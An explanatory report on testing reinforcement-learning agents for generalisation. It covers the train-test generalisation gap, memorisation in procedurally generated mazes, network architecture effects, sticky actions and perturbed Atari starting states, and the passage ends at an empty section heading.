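# Testing Reinforcement-Learning Agents on New Conditions: What a Single-Environment Score Hides and How to Design Train-Test Comparisons

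## What does it mean for a reinforcement-learning agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go, play video games and control robots. Such a program generalises if it also does well in situations it did not meet during training. For much of the field's history, the usual experiments could not show whether a program generalised, because researchers scored it in the same situations in which it had learned.

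### Agent, environment, policy, episode, return

In a simple example, a player starts in one cell of a maze on a square grid and can step up, down, left or right. Another cell holds a goal. Reaching it earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The attempt ends when the player reaches the goal or has taken 500 steps.

The player is the *agent*. The maze, including its walls, goal and rules about reward and time, is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the walls around it, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. The agent picks actions using its *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent observes. At one junction, it might assign 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to make actions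 that led to reward more probable.

An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, gives trips through a maze as an example. An episode's *return* is the total reward collected in it. In this maze the return is either 1 or 0, so the mean return over many episodes is the success rate.

Most algorithms train on a discounted return, in which a reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^*t*^, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal counts as about 0.90 after 100 steps and about 0.67 after 400, so training favours shorter routes. Published scores, however, are normally the plain sum of rewards. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out this mismatch for agents that play Atari games. In this report, "return" without qualification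 means the plain sum.

### Levels, and two things called "seed"

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes an environment called RandomMazes, in which a program can generate millions of mazes. The program picks a side length between 3 and 25 cells and lays out the passages at random. The agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. The layout changes from maze to maze, but the rules, actions and aim stay the same. Each layout is a *level* of the environment, and generating levels by algorithm is called *procedural generation*.

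The generator builds each level from a number called the *level seed*. Level seed 17 gives the same maze every time, and level seed 18 gives a different one. The same team's CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin, has 2^32^ (about 4.3 billion) level seeds.

"Seed" also has a second meaning. A random-number seed sets a neural network's initial weights, so two trainings that use the same algorithm on the same mazes can produce quite different policies. One complete training from its own random initialisation is a *run*, and papers often give the number of runs as a number of seeds. Cobbe and colleagues use the word both ways in a single experiment, with 2^32^ level seeds and results averaged over "5 seeds", meaning five repetitions of the whole experiment. Each repetition also drew a fresh set of training levels, so the repetitions differed in more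 than their initial weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a study of Atari agents, also counts runs as seeds, listing "3 seeds" with ten episodes each.

The phrase "100 seeds" can mean that the agent was tested on a hundred level seeds, which shows how it copes with a hundred mazes, or that training was repeated a hundred times, which shows how much the outcome depends on luck in training. Readers have to find out which of these the experimenters did.

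### Training contexts and test contexts

The standard mathematical description of one maze is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. It has no way to represent a collection of mazes. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) adds one through a hidden parameter, the *context*, on which both the dynamics and the rewards depend. The paper was motivated by websites, where visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. These stay fixed during a visit but may all differ for the next visitor.

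Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, organised the field around a version of this idea. At the start of each episode, the environment samples a context *c* from a distribution *p(c)* and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context determines everything about the problem except the available actions. In the maze environment, *c* is the level seed, but it can also be a list of quantities with an obvious meaning. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, used a small world of four connected rooms, where the context consists of the agent's starting position and direction, the goal's location and the positions of the doorways. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), contexts are physical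 properties such as gravity and friction. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes most work on the problem as relying on this framework.

Some randomness falls outside the context. For example, monsters in a game may move at random, and a programmer could fix their movements with another seed. Kirk and colleagues leave this seed out of the context and assume that it varies freely, reasoning that nobody controls such chance events in the real world.

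An experimenter chooses two sets of contexts, C~train~ and C~test~. The agent learns only on levels from the first set. The experimenter then freezes the policy and measures its mean return on the second. Because the agent gets no practice on the test levels, researchers call the test *zero-shot*. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this restriction to distinguish the field from transfer learning and from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to pick up new tasks quickly. By contrast, the benchmark that Cobbe and colleagues cite as their main inspiration, built on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, allows an agent a million steps of further training on the test levels, so its scores mix what the agent learned beforehand with how fast it adapts.

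A frozen policy's weights can't change, but it can still remember a dead end for the rest of the episode. Kirk and colleagues define the policy as a function of everything that has happened so far in the episode. Cobbe and colleagues gave their maze agents a network with memory because an agent that sees only a small patch of the maze has to keep track of where it has been.

Under this definition, the training and test sets can differ by any amount, and generalising may be impossible. If every maze ended in two identical doors and the generator hid the goal behind one of them at random, no amount of training would help an agent choose the right door first in a new maze. Kirk and colleagues conclude that zero-shot generalisation is a class of problems and that improving it in one setting could harm it in another. Calling an agent general is therefore incomplete without saying which levels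 it trained on and which it was tested on. The test levels may come from the same source as the training levels (an in-distribution test) or differ from them systematically (an out-of-distribution test). Out-of-distribution levels may lie between the training conditions or beyond them.

### The generalisation gap

Write R(π, C) for the mean return of a policy π over the levels in a set C. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

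$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

The first term is the *training score* and the second is the *test score*. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) uses the same difference with discounted returns.

In an invented example, an agent trains on four mazes, and the experimenter then runs it for 100 episodes on each. The agent reaches the goal 100, 98, 100 and 94 times, so its training score is 392/400 = 0.98. On four *held-out* mazes, which the experimenter kept out of training, it succeeds 91, 40, 77 and 52 times, so its test score is 260/400 = 0.65. The gap between the two scores is 0.33.

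Now suppose that the experimenter has no held-out mazes and tests on the training mazes again, so that C~test~ = C~train~. The formula becomes

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) = 0,$$

and it does so for every policy whatever. A second batch of 400 episodes might give 0.97 where the first gave 0.98, but that is sampling noise. A policy that has memorised one route per maze gets a gap of zero, and so does a policy that can find its way through any maze. The zero comes from the design of the experiment and carries no information about the agent.

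Testing an agent only on its training environments can hide the benefit of a method that improves generalisation. Regularisation, for example, discourages a network from memorising its training data, for instance by penalising large weights. It is routine elsewhere in machine learning, but Cobbe and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning made much less use of it. They presume this is because regularisation has no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same. It can even look harmful. Suppose regularisation lowers the score of the agent above from 0.98 to 0.95 on the training mazes but raises it from 0.65 to 0.85 on the held-out mazes. An experimenter who looks only at the training mazes sees a loss of 0.03 and drops the method, missing the gain of 0.20 on the held-out mazes.

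The gap supplements the test score but cannot replace it, because even an agent that moves at random will usually have a gap near zero.

### The older meaning: new states in the same environment

Classical work on generalisation in reinforcement learning, as Kirk and colleagues note, concerned an agent that learns in a single environment and must cope with *states* it has not yet visited there. Researchers began splitting levels into training and test sets much later, and by then they used the term in a different sense.

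An agent in a single small maze hardly needs to generalise. A 25 × 25 grid has at most 625 cells, and a program can store the best move for each in a table. This is impossible in larger environments. The Atari 2600 console has 1,024 bits of working memory, so it has up to 2^1024^ possible memory states, and no agent will visit more than a tiny fraction of them. The agent has to treat a screen it has never seen like similar screens it has seen. Lyle describes two benefits of this kind of generalisation. The agent learns from fewer steps, and it behaves sensibly when it strays into an unfamiliar part of the environment. An agent can generalise very well in this sense within one maze and still be unable to find its way through a second.

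The two meanings are mathematically more similar than they look. If the context is treated as part of the state, "this cell in maze 17" and "this cell in maze 18" are two states of one large process, and a new level is a set of new states. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up their maze experiments in much this way, dividing the possible starting states into a training set and a test set. A new maze still differs from an unvisited part of a training maze, because the agent could not have reached it during training, however much it explored.

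Weltevrede and colleagues built an experiment on that distinction. They trained agents from 40 starting situations in the four-room world and prepared two test sets of 40. In the first, they changed only the agent's position and direction, so the agent could have reached every test start during training. In the second, they also moved the doorways into arrangements that never occurred in training, which made every test start unreachable. Agents that explored more during training scored higher on both sets, although their training scores were about the same as the other agents'. The researchers' mathematical argument covers only the reachable case. For the unreachable case, they suggest more tentatively that varied experience gives the network a better internal representation of the rooms.

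### Why researchers tested agents where they had trained them

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Experimenters normally set some examples aside before training, as a test set, and report the program's score on those. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which announced CoinRun, compares the usual practice in reinforcement learning to testing on the training set.

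In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced the software that made Atari games a standard test for reinforcement-learning agents. They wrote that evaluating an algorithm on its training data can "grossly over-estimate" its performance, so they adjusted their algorithms' settings on five games and tested the algorithms on 50 others. They did not, however, separate training and test levels within a game. On each of the 50 games, a new agent played 5,000 training episodes, followed by 500 evaluation episodes of the same game with learning switched off. This fairly tests whether a *learning algorithm* carries over to new games, but it cannot show whether a trained *policy* carries over to new conditions. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers applied the split between games inconsistently, sometimes choosing settings on the whole suite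 of games or separately for each game.

Part of the reason is how the field conceived of learning. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the formal reinforcement-learning problem has no separate training and testing stages; the agent keeps collecting reward and getting better at it. Following this view, Machado and colleagues recommended dropping the evaluation phase and reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, because that measure favours agents that improve steadily. This advice is sound for an agent that will spend its whole existence in one environment and never stop learning, and a held-out set has no obvious use there. It fits badly with an agent that engineers train in a simulator and then deploy elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues expect many real uses to be of this second kind, since current algorithms are often too unsafe or too slow to learn after deployment.

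Atari also offered very little to hold out for testing. A game in the original software always begins in the same state, the same actions always produce the same outcome, and no generator exists to create new levels. Machado and colleagues later opened up the alternative modes and difficulty settings in the original cartridges, and Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used some of these as held-out environments in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They counted 48 games with more than one variant and 414 variants in all, which is fewer than nine per game, whereas CoinRun can generate billions of levels.

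## How can agents with the same training score differ on new levels?

Moving one term of the gap's definition to the other side gives

$$\text{test score} = \text{training score} - \text{gap}.$$

The same relation holds for changes. If a new training method replaces an old one, and Δ stands for the new value minus the old, then

$$\Delta\text{test} = \Delta\text{train} - \Delta\text{gap}.$$

A single-environment experiment measures only Δtrain. If a method leaves the maze agent's training score at 0.98 but cuts its gap from 0.33 to 0.10, the test score rises from 0.65 to 0.88. Δtrain is still zero, so the method looks useless in that experiment.

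This arithmetic alone doesn't show that we need held-out levels to choose between agents. We need them only if agents with the same training score can have very different gaps between training and test scores. If equal training scores always came with roughly equal gaps, the training score would still rank agents correctly.

The subtraction also assumes that a point of reward means the same on both sets of levels. Kirk and colleagues warn that when it doesn't, the size of the gap may not be informative. They suggest still using the gap to compare algorithms, for example to distinguish those whose test scores are very close.

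### The ceiling on the training score

Most environments also cap the return. In the simple maze, the maximum is 1. An agent can reach it on ten training mazes by learning to find goals in mazes generally, or by learning to recognise each of the ten and follow a stored route. Both policies earn 1 in every training episode, so the reward does not push training from stored routes towards general skill. Once two agents have reached the maximum, any difference between their scores on new levels equals the difference between their train-test gaps.

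The maximum score can hide differences between agents even before they reach it. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents play better with sharper images. The study used Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with generated levels, and rescaled the scores so that 0 matches a random agent and 1 the best possible play. With 200 training levels per game, most agents scored about 0.9 on those levels, leaving about 0.1 for improvement. For the widest version of one network, raising the resolution from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels shrank the gap between training and test scores from about 0.3 to 0.23, while the training score changed only modestly. In a harder version of the games, where agents were further from the maximum, higher resolution brought clear improvements for both networks in the comparison.

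### Mazes in which every agent reached the maximum

Zhang and colleagues built a maze game to find out how much agents with the same training score can differ. The agent walks on a grid with five objects. Two give a reward of 1 each, two give −1 each, and the last, a key, gives 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent receives a penalty of 1 if it has not taken the key after 200 steps, and a penalty of 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. A perfect episode therefore returns 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1 in every maze. An untrained agent usually scores below zero because it runs out of time.

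The game comes in three types. BASIC is an empty room of 9 × 9 cells, BLOCKS is a room of 13 × 13 cells with eight single-cell obstacles, and TUNNEL is the same size as BLOCKS but has internal walls that form corridors. For each type, the researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels and kept a separate pool of levels for testing.

Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, an algorithm that runs several copies of the agent in parallel. Each copy, or worker, plays its own game and sends updates to a shared set of network weights. They used four training workers and added a test worker, which fetched the latest weights, played only test levels and sent no updates back. This let them track the test score throughout training without the test levels influencing the weights.

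Agents reached the maximum training score for every type of maze and every number of training levels, but their test scores varied widely. Test scores rose with the number of training levels and fell as the mazes became more difficult. Agents with only 10 training levels did badly on all three types of maze, and a few agents with small training sets got worse test scores as training went on.

The researchers also examined how individual agents behaved in mazes they considered representative. One agent had trained on ten TUNNEL mazes. In one of those mazes, it collected both valuable objects and reached the key in a little over 30 steps. In a new maze, it took the valuable object nearest its starting point, then stayed in the same corner and repeatedly walked into walls until time ran out.

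Such results also occur outside small grids and with newer algorithms. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained in a single fixed environment with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. According to the paper, the agent's training score had plateaued by 30 million steps, at a level the researchers interpreted as near-optimal, but its rewards on unseen levels stayed low.

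### Random rewards as a test of memory

A large gap between training and test scores shows that part of what an agent learned does not carry over to new levels, but it does not measure how much a network can store about individual mazes. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues removed the pattern that an agent could have learned instead of memorizing each maze.

In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability *p*. The level seed determined the flips, so a given maze had the same rewards every time the agent met it. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1, discarded mazes in which every object had become harmful, and left the test mazes unchanged. At *p* = 0.5, an object's type carries no information about whether it is good or bad. To an agent that cannot tell one maze from another, an object that normally pays 1 is worth

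$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

on average, before the rescaling. An agent can score well in training only by recognising the maze and remembering which objects paid there.

In BASIC mazes with fully random rewards, the study's standard networks scored 2.1 on 10 training mazes, 2.1 on 100 and 2.0 on 1,000. On 10,000 mazes they scored only 1.2, apparently because they had run out of capacity. Their test scores were negative in all four cases. An agent can therefore score nearly perfectly on a thousand different training mazes without having learned anything about which objects are generally worth collecting.

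When *p* = 0.2, most objects keep their usual value, so an agent can learn a general rule, memorise the exceptions, or do some of each. With 1,000 training mazes, the agents scored 2.0 in training and 1.1 in testing. With 10,000, they scored 1.6 in training and 1.5 in testing. The larger set contained too many exceptions to memorise, which lowered the training score, but the agents learned the rule better. An experimenter who chose between these agents by training score would have picked the ones that did worse in testing.

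An agent can memorise its training levels and still learn a skill. One agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with fully random rewards, memorised which objects gave rewards in each maze but also learned to navigate. It found its way around the training mazes easily, and adding noise to them did little to reveal the memorising.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They divided the states into three regions and, with a chosen probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. Each starting state had its own fixed multipliers. Agents that always began from the same starting state learned the random rewards. In the pole task, agents with 100 starting states could not memorise them all and learned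 the true reward instead, but their performance collapsed when the researchers randomised all three regions. As in the mazes, variety in training made the general rule easier to learn relative to memorising.

### Two kinds of network, one training score

The number of training levels explains only part of the difference between agents. Zhang and colleagues also kept the training mazes the same and varied the type of neural network.

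In a fully connected network, every input has its own weight to every unit in the next layer. Learning that a diamond in the top left corner is worth collecting therefore changes different weights from learning this about one in the bottom right. A convolutional network instead slides small sets of weights, called filters, across the whole map, so a filter that responds to a diamond in one cell also responds to a diamond in any other.

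On regular BASIC mazes, without flipped rewards, the agents scored as follows.

| Training mazes | Training score, both networks | Test score, fully connected | Test score, convolutional |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The training score is the same in every row. With 1,000 mazes, the gap between training and test scores is 0.5 for the fully connected networks and 0.1 for the convolutional ones, a difference that an experimenter without test mazes would have missed. With 10 mazes, both kinds of network fail the test, so the convolutional design did not make up for so little variety in training.

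Each figure is an average over three agents. For every setting, the researchers ran 20 trainings, drawing the architecture at random from a list, and kept the three agents with the highest training scores, because some trainings fail completely through an unlucky initialisation. This selection suits the question because it compares agents that all succeeded in training and does not favour those that happened to do well on the test mazes. But the best trainings may not be typical, and the table gives no measure of spread, so the difference of 0.4 at 1,000 mazes is more persuasive than the difference of 0.2 at 10,000.

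Zhang and colleagues explain the result by *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others before it has any data. In a regular maze, a diamond is worth the same wherever it lies. Convolution builds this regularity into the network, while a fully connected network has to learn it from examples. A BASIC room has 81 cells, and in ten mazes any one object appears in at most ten of them. In a thousand mazes, it appears in each cell about a dozen times if the generator places objects evenly.

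If this explanation is right, the convolutional networks should lose their advantage once the regularity disappears, and they did. With 10,000 training mazes and *p* = 0.4, the fully connected networks scored 0.8 on the test mazes and the convolutional ones 0.5. At *p* = 0.5 neither kind scored above zero.

Being too small to memorise as much does not seem to explain why the convolutional networks generalised better. They did score slightly lower in training than the fully connected networks on 10,000 mazes with fully random rewards, at 1.2 against 1.3. But larger convolutional networks reached 1.6 on those random mazes, so they could memorise more than the fully connected ones, and they still generalised better on regular mazes, with a test score of 2.0 against 1.6 after training on 1,000 levels. A network that can memorise will not necessarily rely on memory when the levels contain a pattern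 that suits its design. How to state this match between network and task mathematically remained an open problem.

Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, found a similar effect in Procgen. They started from Impala, a widely used convolutional network whose last layers receive each visual feature together with its position in the image. Their modified network, Impoola, averages each feature over the whole image, which discards much of the information about position. In the easier games, Impala scored nearly as well as Impoola on the training levels but did worse on new ones. When the researchers shifted the characters in the image by some pixels, Impala's action probabilities changed substantially, while Impoola's changed much less.

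Position may not be the whole explanation, because averaging also removes most of the network's weights. In one pair of networks, it reduced the number from 1,441,680 to 409,488. The exceptions still offer some support for the position explanation. In some games the view moves with the player, so a given position on the screen is always the same distance from the player, and information about position should be more useful. Impala did better in two such games, CoinRun and Ninja, but mainly early in training, and its lead faded in the harder setting. It had no advantage in a third, Caveflyer.

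### Improvements that raise both scores

Single-environment experiments can still detect some advances. If a method raises the training score by 0.1 without changing the gap between training and test scores, the test score also rises by 0.1. In Procgen's harder games, Impoola beat Impala on both the training levels and new ones. In the easier games, it also raised both scores when trained with DQN, whose scores were much lower to begin with than those of PPO, the paper's main algorithm. These results fit the ceiling argument that a better network can show its advantage in training when training scores have room to improve.

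A training score can rise because the agent has memorised more levels or because it has become more skilled. In the mazes with fully random rewards, replacing the standard convolutional networks with larger ones raised the training score on 10,000 levels from 1.2 to 1.6, but the test score rose only from −0.1 to 0.1. The training score alone could not show that only about half of the gain carried over to new mazes.

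In some environments the gap is small for every agent, so the training score is a reasonable guide. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found no overfitting in the pole-balancing task when the agent received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but they did find it when the agent received images. In another task, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, five training seeds were enough for the agent to handle new box positions. When they used five boxes and told the agent which one was the target, it overfitted even with 100 training seeds. An experimenter needs to test on held-out levels to know whether the gap is small.

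### When one environment is enough

A deeper objection is that an agent may not need to generalise. If a robot will ever perform just one movement at one workstation, only its score there matters to its owner.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this case by separating fitting from overfitting. They start from a *target distribution*, which is the set of conditions the designer intends the method for and how likely each one is. Fitting means specialising in the target at the expense of everything outside it, which they consider always desirable. Overfitting means specialising in the evaluation at the expense of the target. The workstation robot cannot overfit by this definition, because its target is a single condition and it is evaluated on that same condition.

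Most researchers don't need an agent for the particular environment they test on. They use Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an agent must drive an underpowered car up a hill, because they hope that a method that works there will work elsewhere. Whiteson and colleagues point out that a designer could beat every learning algorithm on Mountain Car by submitting a program that already contains the best policy and learns nothing. They think results from one environment can still be meaningful if designers make a good-faith effort to ignore what they know about it, but even well-meaning designers may build that knowledge in without noticing.

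They were mainly concerned with the learning algorithm and its settings. They thought that overfitting the policy to its data was typically not a problem in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can supply unlimited fresh data. The maze experiments show a limit to this argument, since an agent can play a billion steps of fresh experience and still see only the same ten mazes.

Some researchers have recently trained on a single problem on purpose. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a language model while it worked on one scientific or engineering problem. The model made 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, at a total cost of around $500 per problem. On one task, writing a fast program for a graphics processor, its best program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best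 human entry.

The researchers don't need to test the policy on held-out problems here, since they keep only the program it produces. Even the policy's mean return matters little. As Yuksekgonul and colleagues note, a policy with a very low average is good enough if it produces one record-breaking solution.

Memorised behaviour can also be useful as one part of a more flexible agent. Zhang and colleagues compare it to human muscle memory, which lets people act quickly without thinking through each detail. Such skills can be narrow. In their example, a bicycle's front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebar right, and relearning to ride it can take months. That narrowness doesn't matter to someone who will only ever ride ordinary bicycles.

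### Training somewhere other than the target

An agent meant for a single environment should not necessarily train there. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared agents trained in the test environment with agents trained in a different one.

The researchers rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout as simple grid games and made 60 variations. Many of these changed the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action. The researchers added random noise to these probabilities and rescaled them to sum to one. This allowed normally impossible events, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square. One set of agents trained in the noisy game and another in the original, and the researchers tested both in the noisy game. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results were averaged over 500 agents.

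In many variations, the agents trained in the noise-free game scored higher, even though the other agents had experience of the noise. The same happened with some more natural changes, such as a different movement pattern for the computer's paddle in Pong. The effect is named after a comparison with tennis: a player may master the strokes faster indoors and then cope better with wind than someone who learned outside.

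Because of this effect, the agent with the higher test score can also have the larger gap between training and test scores. An agent trained and tested in the same noisy game has a gap of zero by construction. An agent trained in the quiet game may well score lower when it is tested in the noisy one. If it still scores higher there than the first agent, it is the better agent for the noisy game, but choosing the agent with the smallest gap would rule it out.

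The effect did not appear everywhere. Bono and colleagues looked at which combinations of state and action each kind of agent had tried during training. The agents from the quiet game tended to do as well or better when both kinds had tried mostly the same combinations, but the agents from the noisy game tended to win when the combinations differed more. Bono told MIT News, in *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025), that a player who practises only the forehand indoors will struggle outdoors if they also need a backhand there.

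As evidence for this account, the paper reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in experience and the indoor agents' lead. As the paper defines these quantities, a positive correlation would count against the account, so there is probably a sign error. The association is modest whichever sign is correct.

No policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, so wherever the indoor agents won, the agents trained in the noise had not found the best policy, even though their scores had levelled off. The indoor agents had the advantage of easier learning, which a stronger algorithm might not need. Most of the experiments used methods that store a separate value for each state and action in a table, and only a supplementary test on Pac-Man used neural networks. Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to real-world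 environments and to deep reinforcement learning more widely.

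## Can small changes to the training environment reveal overfitting?

Testing on held-out levels requires someone to design extra levels or write a generator for them. An easier method is to keep the one training environment and disturb it slightly during the test, by moving the starting point or interfering with the agent's actions. An agent that has only memorised what to do should lose points, while one that has learned to play should cope. The method is very good at detecting programs that memorise a sequence of actions, but neural networks usually memorise in a different way.

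### Brute, a program that replays its best game

The original Atari software always responded to the same actions in the same way, so a program could earn a high score by finding one good sequence of joystick moves and repeating it. Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called Brute that does this.

Brute stores a tree of everything it has tried. Each branch is a sequence of actions, with the screens and rewards that followed. Because the game is deterministic, repeating a branch always gives the same rewards. Brute follows the best branch it has found so far and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. The stored screens don't affect its choices, because the actions already determine every screen. In a 2015 comparison, Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

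Machado and colleagues ran Brute on five games for 50 million frames each and compared it with DQN, a widely used method in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action. Brute beat DQN in Asterix (6,909 points to 3,501) and Space Invaders (1,432 to 673) but lost in the other three games, including Freeway (1.1 to 32.2). Its wins were still a problem for the benchmark, because a program that only replays a recording is useless when events don't repeat exactly.

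### Random starts, no-op starts and sticky actions

One remedy is to vary where each episode begins. In a *no-op start*, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, often up to 30, before taking control. In a *human start*, it takes over from a position that a human player reached. Researchers who control the environment can also use a *random start* and place the agent anywhere.

After the start, however, the game is still deterministic, so a program can store a separate action sequence for each of 31 no-op starts. Machado and colleagues report that methods like Brute still do well under no-op and human starts. In Freeway, waiting at the beginning has no effect.

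They therefore proposed *sticky actions*, which disturb the whole episode. At every frame, the environment ignores the agent's new choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. If *a~t~* is the action the agent chooses and *A~t~* the one the environment carries out, then

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 0.75,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25.\end{cases}$$

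Atari agents usually choose an action once every four frames, and the software holds it for all four. A new action starts about a third of a frame late on average. The agent loses the new action entirely only if the old one repeats on all four frames, which has a probability of 0.25^4^, or about 0.004. An agent that watches the screen can easily correct for this.

A recorded sequence of actions does much worse. If it contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75^20^, or about 0.003. After the first late change, Brute is on a branch of its tree that it has hardly explored. With sticky actions, Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's score went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

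Machado and colleagues also reproduce an older experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, who tested two versions of another algorithm on 61 games. The version that memorised did better than the version trained with some randomness in undisturbed games, but much worse under mild noise. Sticky actions have since become a common default. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for training agents, reports that sticky actions typically lower scores but that Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, still outperforms DQN.

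### Why noise does not expose a neural network

DQN's steady scores show that it was not replaying a fixed sequence of actions, but a network that has memorised its levels might also pass the test. Zhang and colleagues checked this with their maze agents, which were trained without added noise. They scored each agent on its training mazes with sticky actions, with a random starting cell, and with both, and compared the results with its score on new mazes.

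In the BASIC mazes, agents trained on only ten levels, which had failed on new mazes, kept high scores on all three noisy versions of the old ones, as did agents that had memorised random rewards. When the researchers varied the stickiness from 0 to 1, the curves for agents trained on 10 mazes and agents trained on 10,000 were almost identical, so the noisy scores could not distinguish the two groups even though their test scores were very different.

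Individual episodes suggest why. In one, the agent that had trained on ten TUNNEL mazes and got stuck in a new one was running in a familiar maze. It tried to step right, but the environment repeated its previous action and moved it up, so it stepped back down and tried again. It finished in about 45 steps, compared with a little over 30 without noise, and lost only a few hundredths of a point.

Brute memorises which action to take at each moment, so a delay makes its later actions come at the wrong time. The network had instead learned which action to take for each picture of the maze. When a sticky action moves the agent one cell off its route, the new picture is probably one it saw in training, because it samples its actions at random and often strayed from the route then. Zhang and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table. Sticky actions change the timing of moves but not the positions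 of the walls, objects and rewards, which the network had memorised.

The agent even succeeded in one episode with a stickiness of 0.99. In that test, the environment repeated the action the agent had *chosen* one step earlier, which in a maze usually still leads towards the goal. When the environment instead repeated the action last *carried out*, as in the formula above, very high stickiness made every agent fail, whether or not it generalised.

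Random starts are a larger disturbance and can reveal more overfitting. When the researchers moved the same TUNNEL agent to another cell of a familiar maze, it stayed trapped in a corner for all 200 steps. That was a single episode chosen as an illustration. In the BASIC mazes, average scores stayed high with random starts. Random starts also failed to reveal overfitting in the agent that had memorised random rewards while learning to navigate.

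Noise can also lower the better agent's score. In one episode, an agent trained on 10,000 mazes lost a full point when a repeated action moved it onto a harmful object. Noisy scores agreed with scores on new mazes only when agents had trained on enough levels to generalise well anyway, which meant more than 1,000 in TUNNEL. Adding the noise during training raised test scores a little, but the agents could still memorise random rewards almost perfectly in the BASIC mazes.

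### Altered starting states in Amidar

A stronger test changes something that stayed constant throughout training. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, avoids five enemies, and scores the first time it covers each line segment. They rebuilt the game so they could edit its starting state.

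They distinguish three kinds of state. *On-policy* states are those the trained agent normally reaches. *Off-policy* states are ones it could reach if it behaved differently. *Unreachable* states obey the rules of the game, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the usual start. To produce off-policy states, the team let humans or other agents play for 100 to 900 steps before the tested agent took over, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game. To produce unreachable states, they edited the board before play by removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a line segment, filling in up to four segments, or placing the player somewhere else.

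The agent was an improved DQN, trained until its score levelled off after about 50 million actions. In one example, filling in a single segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude, even though this left the board slightly closer to completion. Filled segments and new player positions hurt its performance most overall. In these games, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without covering one segment. It also consistently overestimated how much reward it would collect.

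A low score on an altered board could mean that the board is harder. To check, Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on each kind of altered board. These agents earned 90% of the normal reward with new player positions and 77% with filled segments, so difficulty explains little of the original agent's sharp drop on those boards. With enemies removed, even an agent trained without them earned only 14%, so the original agent's low score in that condition is poor evidence of overfitting.

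### Alternative game modes

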